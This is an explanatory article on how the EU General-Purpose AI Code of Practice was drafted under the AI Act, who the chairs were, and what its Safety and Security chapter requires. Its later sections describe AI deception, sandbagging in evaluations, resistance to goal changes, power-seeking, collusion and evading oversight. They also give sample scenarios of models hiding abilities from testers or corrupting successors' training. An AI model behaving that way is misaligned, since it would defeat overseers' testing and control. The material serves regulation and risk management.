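# Safety researchers and the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

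## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the purpose of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts, several of them known for their work on catastrophic risks from AI, wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025 at the invitation of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Act defines developers' duties in general terms and leaves most of the detail open, which determined how much the experts could decide.

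### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The Act binds companies that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

The original proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices such as social scoring. The next covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit, and the last two cover uses with limited or minimal risk. This scheme works when a developer builds a system for a known purpose, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, which can draft a contract, write software and answer a medical question, and which other companies build into products that its developer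 never sees.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made that gap hard to ignore. The member states' governments wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, while the European Parliament preferred separate duties for what it called foundation models. Neither proposed a code of practice. The idea seems to go back to a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested binding rules for such models and suggested codes of conduct instead, with technical standards to follow. Negotiators then wrote codes of practice into the Act in the closed talks that settle most EU laws.

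Those talks left no public record, so any account of the reasons for the choice is partly inference. Speed was probably one reason. Methods for testing advanced models were changing from month to month, and a statute is slow to amend. The EU usually supplies technical detail through harmonised standards, which are specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These take years to write, and a code could supply the detail in the meantime. When the Code appeared in July 2025, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose models.

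### Two layers of duty

Article 53 applies to every provider, meaning a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, whether paid or free. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* lists four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers that training produces) public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

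Article 55 adds further duties for models with systemic risk. In the wording that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces (the institute is a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI), the provider of such a model must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
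- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 names no specific risks, sets no level at which a risk becomes too high for release, and does not specify whether anyone outside the company must do the testing. Lawmakers deliberately left these questions to the Code. Article 56, in the original version on ai-act-law.eu, lists what a code should cover, including "the type and nature of the systemic risks" and the procedures for assessing and managing them. Drafting the Code would therefore involve proposing what the most consequential words in Article 55 mean in practice.

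The AI Office supervises these rules. It is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and under Article 3 of the Act any reference to the AI Office counts as a reference to the Commission. The same institution therefore organised the drafting of the Code, took part in approving it and now enforces the duties in the Act that the Code covers.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

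The Act covers "systemic risk" and "high risk" in different parts. A hiring tool is high-risk because of its use, while systemic risk is a property of certain models regardless of their use.

Point 65 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, sets several conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for instance through the many products that companies build on one model. A model that could help an amateur produce a biological weapon easily fits this definition. Discrimination and threats to democracy are harder to place, because the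 definition mentions fundamental rights and society but also ties the risk to the most advanced capabilities. They became the subject of a long dispute during the drafting of the Code.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. This standard changes over time, because a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may no longer be three years later. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission described systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact.

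Capabilities are difficult to measure and open to dispute, so lawmakers added a numerical proxy. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, unless its provider shows otherwise, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A single high-end AI chip of the early 2020s could perform roughly 10^15 of these a second at its peak, and at that rate would need about 317 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days, or more like a month in practice, since chips rarely run at their peak. Training on that scale is expensive but not unusual for a large technology company. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page gives 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk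 threshold, as the level above which a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing-power threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, according to Article 52 as reproduced in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a provider can contest this classification. The provider must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk despite the computing power behind it, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge noted in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert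 from a panel of scientific advisers, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

It is not clear exactly how many companies this covers. The Commission refers only to a "small number" of providers. Shortly before the rules took effect, the Malaysian newspaper The Star, in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), listed Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral among the developers affected by the rules for systemic-risk and foundation models, without separating the two groups. The number of models has probably grown faster than the number of companies, since one developer may release several large models a year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months,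 and that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023.

The threshold can also miss important models. A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that a company can reach frontier capabilities with less computing power. The Commission can change the threshold and describes it as under review, but the consolidated law of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. A change to the threshold can make the Code's safety provisions relevant to more companies without any change to the Code's text.

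### What a signature is worth in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, but all providers of general-purpose models must comply with Article 53, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also comply with Article 55. Under two nearly identical paragraphs, Article 53(4) and Article 55(2), a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

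Commentators have sometimes overstated the Code's legal effect. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, wrote that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", so that regulators will assume that a company adhering to it complies with the Act. In EU product law, that phrase means that the authority must assume a product is lawful unless it can prove otherwise. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act deal with codes and harmonised standards in consecutive sentences, but attach the presumption only to the standards.

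The Code's drafters took the same cautious view. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the official text of the safety chapter, acknowledges in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". This alone would not quite refute CSET, because an authority can rebut a presumption, so a presumption is not conclusive either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, made the matter much clearer. Its recital 41 describes codes under Article 56 as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital explains a law and does not create rules, but this one is consistent with the wording of the articles, which leaves little room for dispute.

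Following the Code therefore does not, in principle, guarantee compliance with the Act, and a company can comply without signing. Signing still has considerable practical advantages. In its guidance on signing, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and to treat those that need time to implement all of it as acting in good faith. Companies that do not sign must report their own measures and explain why these suffice, and they can expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

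In that guidance, the Commission expects companies that don't sign the Code to justify their approach, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the Code. A developer that rejects the Code may therefore still be measured against it. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years.

### Chapters, approval and timetable

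The Code has three chapters, published separately on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Transparency and Copyright chapters help all providers with their duties under Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, counts 40 measures across the three chapters.

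The experts who wrote the chapters could not give them legal effect. Under Article 56 as it stood in 2025, that was up to the AI Office and the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. They had to assess whether the Code adequately covered Articles 53 and 55, and both published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025. The original Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, so it was unclear what counted as an "approved" code. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treated a positive assessment as enough. The 2026 amendment abolished the formal act. In the amended version, which Holistic AI's *Article 56* page reproduces, the Commission makes the assessment itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

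The Act also allowed the Commission to impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had to consider what the Commission might adopt instead.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting, with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
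| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code, which the drafters missed amid heavy lobbying |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the final Code |
| 1 August 2025 | Favourable assessments by the AI Office and the AI Board |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties under Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers begin for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement begins for models already on the market before August 2025 |

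The Act deliberately left a year between the start of providers' duties and the start of enforcement. The European Commission's announcement of the Code, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), set out separate enforcement dates for new and existing models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the interval as time for providers to work with the AI Office before the Office could demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls. The 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, and the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

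## The thirteen chairs and what they could decide

Article 56 of the Act let the AI Office invite developers to help draw up codes of practice, and allowed civil society groups, academics and other experts to support the work. It did not provide for independent chairs, which were modelled on the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Many auditors thought companies had promised too little in the first version of that code, in 2018, and for the revision the Commission pressed participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer (2024) wrote in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that the AI Office used this experience as its blueprint. Kai Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), and Cornelia Kutterer advised SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing the risks of advanced AI. They called the future chairs the "de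 facto pen holders" but expected AI companies to dominate the drafting.

Some MEPs shared that worry. In July 2024 a group including Brando Benifei, who helped draft the Act, wrote that the AI Office must involve civil society and academics as well as companies, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024).

### How the AI Office chose the chairs

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer to chair one of four working groups. Applications were open from 30 July to 25 August 2024. The Office would judge candidates on their expertise, independence and ability to run a large consultation. Candidates could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the drafting. The post was unpaid and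 involved weekly work, with some intensive periods, from September 2024 to April 2025.

These conditions excluded anyone with a stake in an AI company and favoured people whose university or non-profit would let them work unpaid for eight months. Few specialists in the most advanced models meet both conditions, and many of those few work on safety. The terms of the call may therefore explain the number of safety researchers among the chairs just as well as a preference inside the AI Office would.

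In the week before the opening meeting, the Commission had still not named the chairs. Three MEPs sent it a written question that week: Voss from the centre-right, Svenja Hahn from the liberals and Kim van Sparrentak from the Greens. They asked how it was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate Code in so short a time, as Kroet (2024) reported in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*. A change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs*. The Commission had not replied when it announced the names on 30 September. Parltrack's *3 Written questions of Svenja HAHN* lists a question on the same appointments under 5 December, three weeks after the first draft appeared.

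The MEPs also doubted the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. They did not yet have the thirteen names, so they cannot have been judging the individuals. They probably wanted more experts from abroad, since Voss's head of office had argued a month earlier that internationally renowned chairs would give the Code legitimacy and make it easier for non-European companies to accept. The Commission's list partly met that wish. It placed ten of the thirteen under EU countries, but at least seven worked at institutions in North America or Britain.

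### Who the thirteen were

The European Commission (2024) published a short biography of each chair and vice-chair, and most of the table below comes from these. Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright, group 2 with risk assessment, group 3 with technical mitigation and group 4 with the internal governance of AI companies. Groups 2, 3 and 4 together wrote what became the Safety and Security chapter. In the last column, a "safety researcher" is someone whose main work is preventing severe harm from advanced AI, through either technical research or governance.

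| Group | Name and role | Post when appointed | Earlier or other work | Safety researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Human-centric AI | No |
| 1 | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt | European and international copyright law | No |
| 1 | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Society lead at Stanford's centre for research on foundation models | Societal impact of general-purpose models | No |
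| 1 | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | Law professor, University of Ottawa | Regulation of digital technology, human rights | No |
| 2 | Matthias Samwald, chair | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | AI for medicine and science, including its reliability | Doubtful |
| 2 | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Standards for frontier AI; earlier, algorithmic bias | Probably |
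| 2 | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent systems designer | Built teams at the UK AI Safety Institute; earlier at DeepMind | Yes |
| 3 | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, an AI institute | Deep learning; 2018 Turing Award | Yes |
| 3 | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | Director of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin | Lead writer of an international report on AI safety | Yes |
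| 3 | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge | Adviser to the UK technology secretary; co-founded the AI Safety Institute | Yes |
| 4 | Marietje Schaake, chair | Fellow at two Stanford centres | MEP from 2009 to 2019; technology policy | No |
| 4 | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | GovAI, a research centre on AI governance; adjunct fellow at a US think tank | AI regulation, control of computing power; seconded to the UK Cabinet Office | Yes |
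| 4 | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University | Technical AI governance | Probably |

Five people clearly fit the definition, and Ziosi and Reuel probably do. Bengio is the least obvious of the five because he made his reputation in deep learning, the technique behind current AI, but by 2024 he was also chairing the international report on AI safety. Samwald is hard to place. The Commission's biography describes Samwald as a researcher in medical AI with an interest in safety, while Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, credited Samwald with good work on testing models in *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). Campos also described all nine chairs and vice-chairs on the safety side as experts in AI risk management, though that description fits Schaake, a politician and writer on technology policy, less well.

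Safety researchers held at least five of the nine seats on the safety side, but only one of its three chairs. They held every seat in group 3. Samwald led the group that had to list the risks, and Schaake led the group on companies' internal governance.

Several of the thirteen already knew each other's work from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by Bengio and supported by 30 countries, the UN and the EU. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) names Privitera as lead writer and Bommasani as a member of the writing group. Oliver sat on the report's advisory panel. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), came out in January 2025, between the second and third drafts of the Code, and lists Privitera, Bommasani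 and Oliver as authors. Schaake came later, as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence without endorsing any particular policy or regulatory approach. In the Code, by contrast, some of the same people could write down what companies should do about the risks they had been describing.

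Rajkumar and Zacherl had a second connection through the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. Rajkumar co-founded it while advising the technology secretary. Zacherl helped build its technical research team and the team that evaluates autonomous systems. The small size of the field explains these overlaps more simply than coordination would. Campos likewise said that few people understood risk management for frontier AI.

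### The drafting cycle

The Office wanted the Code in nine months and planned three rounds of comment on successive drafts. A public consultation opened alongside the call for chairs and closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, which were to be the basis for the first draft. The plenary, a meeting of all participants, first met on 30 September. Participants could join any of the working groups, which all met online.

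The chairs started work in October, and the first draft appeared on 14 November. The working groups discussed it from 18 to 21 November and the plenary on 22 November, according to theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Written comments were due at noon on 28 November, and participants sent 354. The chairs then had three weeks to read the comments, agree on changes and produce the second draft, which appeared on 19 December.

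The second round was slower, partly because of the holidays. A survey opened when the draft was released. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the dates that followed. The working groups met in the week of 13 January 2025. A week later the chairs held workshops reserved for AI developers and met a subgroup of the AI Board. The plenary met on 27 January to sum up. This round brought 336 submissions, and the third draft followed on 11 March. Participants had until 30 March to comment, and during that time there were working-group meetings, more developer workshops and another plenary. The final text followed in July.

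By the third draft the chairs had received more than 1,100 submissions, though many organisations must have written more than once. Under the Office's call, the participants were to look for common ground, and the chairs' main task was to "synthesise" what they received. The call describes no vote. The final Code was to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while putting the law into practice convincingly. When two comments contradicted each other, as comments from a developer and a civil society group often would, the chairs were the first to choose between them.

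The fast pace limited how carefully the chairs could choose. In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they admitted that they had lacked the time to develop detailed proposals. They listed open questions instead and warned that they might add, remove or change any measure. A participant who wanted something in the Code therefore had good reason to offer finished wording. Large companies can supply that more easily than small non-profits, but a specialist research group can too.

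### What the chairs controlled and what bound them

The chairs controlled the text's structure, level of detail and underlying principles. The principles in the first draft show some of their priorities. The chairs called for stricter measures for more significant risks and for "uncertain risks of severe harm", so that a lack of firm evidence would not excuse a company from acting. They wrote that risk assessment might need to treat deliberate misuse separately from unintended harm, including "misalignment", in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They also suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a company whose model shows a certain dangerous capability must have certain safeguards in place.

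The chairs could depart from the AI Office's plans, at least on matters of form. In its call, the Office planned for key performance indicators (measurable targets for each commitment) where appropriate, and the chairs intended to include them when they wrote the first draft. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the indicators, strengthened the reporting commitments and told participants not to expect indicators in the final version.

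The chairs had less freedom over the Code's substance. They described themselves as "principally guided" by the Act and took its terms and definitions as given. They could propose what "systemic risk" should mean in practice but could not change the definition or add a duty with no basis in Articles 53 and 55. Article 56 also required them to take account of international approaches, including the work of the AI safety institutes that two of them had helped build.

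The AI Office appointed the chairs, organised the meetings and oversaw the whole process. It also had a direct part in the most contested question of substance, the list of systemic risks. Under the call, group 2 was to work out that list "based on a proposal by the AI Office", so the safety researchers did not start from scratch. The call provided for one chair to coordinate all four groups in close cooperation with the Office, though the Commission's announcement gave nobody that title. Hired consultancies were to handle the logistics.

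The finished text then needed a favourable assessment from the AI Office and the AI Board. During the drafting, the chairs met representatives of the member states and members of the European Parliament, so they could learn of objections before the end. Developers had a less formal veto, because the Code was voluntary and a demanding text that no large developer signed would have achieved little. The Office planned to let developers state at the closing plenary whether they expected to use the Code.

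The list of appointments shows that at least five safety researchers had the opportunity to shape the text, but not who shaped a particular clause. The drafts carry the names of all thirteen and attribute no passage to any one of them. A provision on misalignment might have come from Bengio's group, from a submission, from the AI Office or from the Act itself, whose recitals already mention unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent. Gardhouse and colleagues concluded that industry participation shaped the Code "to a significant extent", but safety researchers could also have strongly influenced other provisions, or even the same ones.

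### Safety organisations without a chair

Other people from the safety field took part as ordinary participants. They included staff of the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI, and two AI policy think tanks, The Future Society and Pour Demain. Campos also named METR, a US non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the research organisation RAND.

The Office's admission rules required civil society organisations to have a presence in the EU and to show that they represented a wider group. Academics, independent experts and organisations with relevant expertise needed no European presence, which is probably how American research groups got in. Once admitted, participants could speak in the working groups and comment in writing on each draft, but the chairs decided which comments to adopt.

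Campos gave the fullest account of why safety researchers thought the Code was worth their time. Before the Code, anyone with a better way to assess or reduce a risk had to persuade an AI company to adopt it voluntarily, and companies seldom did if it had any downside for them. Several measures in the Code require signatories to follow the state of the art. Campos expected that if the AI Office recognised a new method as state of the art, it could ask companies to adopt it within perhaps eight to twelve months. Campos also thought the Code would strengthen the position of outside testers, who had avoided harsh findings for fear that companies would stop working with them. Company representatives had told Campos that they gave the Code much higher priority than voluntary pledges such as those AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

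Campos said this in August 2025, after the Code had turned out well from SaferAI's point of view, so some of the reasoning may be hindsight. SaferAI also works on risk modelling and risk estimation, and the Code creates demand for both. Still, the argument explains why a small organisation would spend ten months commenting on drafts of a voluntary document. SaferAI had earlier published its own risk-management framework, which Campos said the Code had "largely improved upon". The Code does resemble that framework, but the chairs also drew on the published literature and on companies' existing practices, so SaferAI's ideas could have reached the text even if it had submitted nothing.

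The non-profits that took part in the drafting had different priorities. Partnership on AI stressed clear guidance for developers and responsible innovation. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) complained that the first draft prioritised theoretical safety risks over documented harms to fundamental rights.

Zacherl, one of the vice-chairs, provided the content for the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online version of the Code.

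### The chairs' own account

When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the nine chairs and vice-chairs on the safety side issued a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wrote that the work involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. The hope of shaping global standards helps to explain why people based in Montréal, Stanford and Oxford worked unpaid for months on a European compliance document.

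The statement does not identify the trade-offs or the legal constraints. Most of it consists of requests to the Commission, which are more revealing because they concern matters the chairs could not settle themselves.

The most pressing issue was how many companies the chapter would cover. The chairs had assumed about 5 to 15 providers, and wrote that they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. But estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to give companies a quick way to contest their classification, or to consider criteria other than computing power. Campos reported that they had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26. Their assumption matters for reading the chapter, because duties that are reasonable for a dozen of the richest technology companies could be excessive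 for a university spin-off.

The chairs also asked for regular reviews, which the AI Office now plans, and for emergency updates in rare cases. They wanted the Office to have 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, with faster recruitment and better pay for technical staff, and they cited the UK institute as the example to follow. They praised the Office's staff but thought there were too few of them, and wrote that because of urgent deadlines, nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier of AI.

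The chairs described existing legal protection for whistleblowers as limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI. Campos considered the lack of mandatory whistleblower protection one of the Code's biggest failures. The first three drafts had included such protection, but the fourth did not. Campos suspected pressure from a large company but was not sure. In their statement, the chairs described the problem as a gap in EU law and did not mention companies.

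## What the adopted Safety and Security chapter requires

The nine chairs and vice-chairs on the safety side produced the 40-page *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). It contains ten commitments, each divided into measures, followed by a glossary and four appendices. Much of the substance is in the appendices, which contain the list of risks, the standards for testing and the security measures. In their joint statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models the chapter covers.

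Commitments 1 to 7 form one procedure. A signatory writes a Framework, its standing document on how it manages systemic risks (Commitment 1). For each model, it identifies the risks (2), analyses them (3) and decides whether they are acceptable (4). It puts safeguards on the model's behaviour (5), protects the model from theft (6) and explains to the AI Office in a Model Report why it went ahead (7). Under the remaining commitments, which apply throughout, the signatory assigns responsibility for this work (8), reports serious incidents (9) and keeps records, some of which it may have to publish (10).

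A signatory must go through the full procedure before it places a model on the market. During development and after release, it also runs "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in the Framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests testing each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, before more teams get access to the model, and before the model starts running important internal operations.

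How strict the chapter's requirements are depends partly on its glossary. "Best practice" means the method that providers of the models it covers accept as best. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods for model testing, risk modelling and risk estimation, so a company cannot defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors use it too. Many other duties require only what is "appropriate", which leaves more room for argument.

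### The four specified risks

After a long dispute over the list, the final text names four risks that every signatory must assess for every model.

The chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk is that a model enables an attack or accident with such weapons or materials. This includes making it much easier for malicious actors to design, acquire or use them, and greatly increasing the harm they could do. The cyber offence risk is that a model makes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, easier or more damaging, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities automatically. For both risks, a company has to estimate how much its model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

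Harmful manipulation is the risk that a model enables someone to strategically distort people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", so the definition probably excludes a chatbot that misleads one ordinary user. The text emphasises long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

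Loss of control is the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the other three defined risks, which concern what a model enables people to do, this one can come from the model's own behaviour. Because the definition joins the three abilities with "or", a model that shuts down on command but resists retraining would still raise this risk. So would a model that obeys only most of the time, because control has to be reliable. The definition does not specify how much harm must follow. For doubtful cases, Samwald and colleagues refer to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market.

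The text also lists where loss of control may come from:

- misalignment with human intent or values;
- self-reasoning, meaning that a model can reason about itself and its surroundings, and may know when someone is testing it;
- self-replication and self-improvement;
- deception;
- resistance to changes in its goals;
- power-seeking behaviour;
- creating or improving other AI models or systems autonomously.

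A separate appendix gives a longer list of sources for all systemic risks. It distinguishes capabilities, or what a model can do, from propensities, or what it tends to do. The fourteen capabilities include evading human oversight, long-horizon planning, self-replication and automating AI research. The ten propensities include power-seeking, which is listed in the same entry as "goal-pursuing" and harmful resistance to goal modification. Other propensities include colluding with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have.

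The distinction between capabilities and propensities affects how a company tests. Testers can find out whether a model is able to evade oversight by instructing it to try, but they have to observe what it does without such instructions to find out whether it tends to seek power. The drafters put "power-seeking" and "colluding" in quotation marks in the list of propensities, perhaps to avoid implying that models have intentions.

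Gardhouse and colleagues noted that several of these sources, including adaptive learning and collusion or failed coordination between AI systems, closely match the problems that AI agents raise. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The chapter applies to models, but it requires companies to consider the tools and software that others are likely to connect to those models.

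Each signatory must also look for risks beyond the four specified ones. It starts from the five types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, from public health to society as a whole. The appendix gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, and harm to animals and other non-humans. The signatory then decides which of these risks are systemic for its model. A systemic risk must also meet the rest of the Act's definition, including the link to the most advanced capabilities. Speed and irreversibility count towards classifying a risk as systemic. A signatory must therefore consider discrimination, but may conclude that it needs no further analysis.

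For every risk it keeps, the company writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about. In one sample scenario from METR, a model deliberately does badly in tests to hide its abilities until the company deploys it without adequate safeguards. In another, a model corrupts the training of its successors so that they inherit dangerous tendencies.

### Testing before release

The company then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It may express these estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate". The evidence comes from literature, incident databases, expert interviews and, above all, tests of the model. Appendix 3 sets the standards for these tests.

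A test can easily understate what a model can do if the testers write poor instructions, give the model too little computing time or leave out tools that real users would have. The chapter therefore requires strong elicitation, which means technical work to bring out everything a model can do. At a minimum, the testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being tested, and must set the model up the way the company expects customers to use it. If the concern is a criminal hacking group, for example, the testers should give the model the software and extra training that such a group could supply.

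The company must also minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by "sandbagging", which means underperforming on purpose. The glossary's definition of deception explicitly includes a model that detects an evaluation and holds back. Sandbagging is particularly serious in this procedure because the company would then judge the risk, choose safeguards and report to the AI Office based on a false result.

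The company must also test whether its safeguards hold up against people who try to trick the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Its testing teams need relevant expertise, enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Where appropriate, they also need access to the model's internal workings. They must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods, so a company could justify a shorter period.

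Besides running internal tests, a company must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release, with two exemptions. It needs no external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already accepted. It may also proceed without them if it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why the exemption applied.

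The evaluators need expertise in the risk and in testing models, adequate information security and, if they need access to confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The company must give them adequate access, time and resources, under the same standards as its own teams. It must include any available reports from them in its Model Report and explain whether and how their input affected its decision, but it can go ahead against their advice.

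An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This definition does not settle whether a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer's contracts would qualify. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts suggested clarifying the system, including its criteria for financial and management independence, and the Office's views may still change.

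Even with these standards, different companies' results can be hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and formats differ. It also found that evaluations focus on ordinary public release and cover trusted access programmes less consistently. GovAI employed Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs, when he was appointed.

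### Outside testers after release

Measure 3.5 gives external evaluators a separate role once a model is on the market. The company must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the model produces a chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its answer, the evaluators must be able to see that too. The company must also publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It does not have to provide this access for a risk on which the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

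The measure also bars signatories from taking legal or technical action against these evaluators for their tests or for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. They must not, for example, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after the signatory learns of the findings. Signatories may not train their models on these tests without the evaluators' permission.

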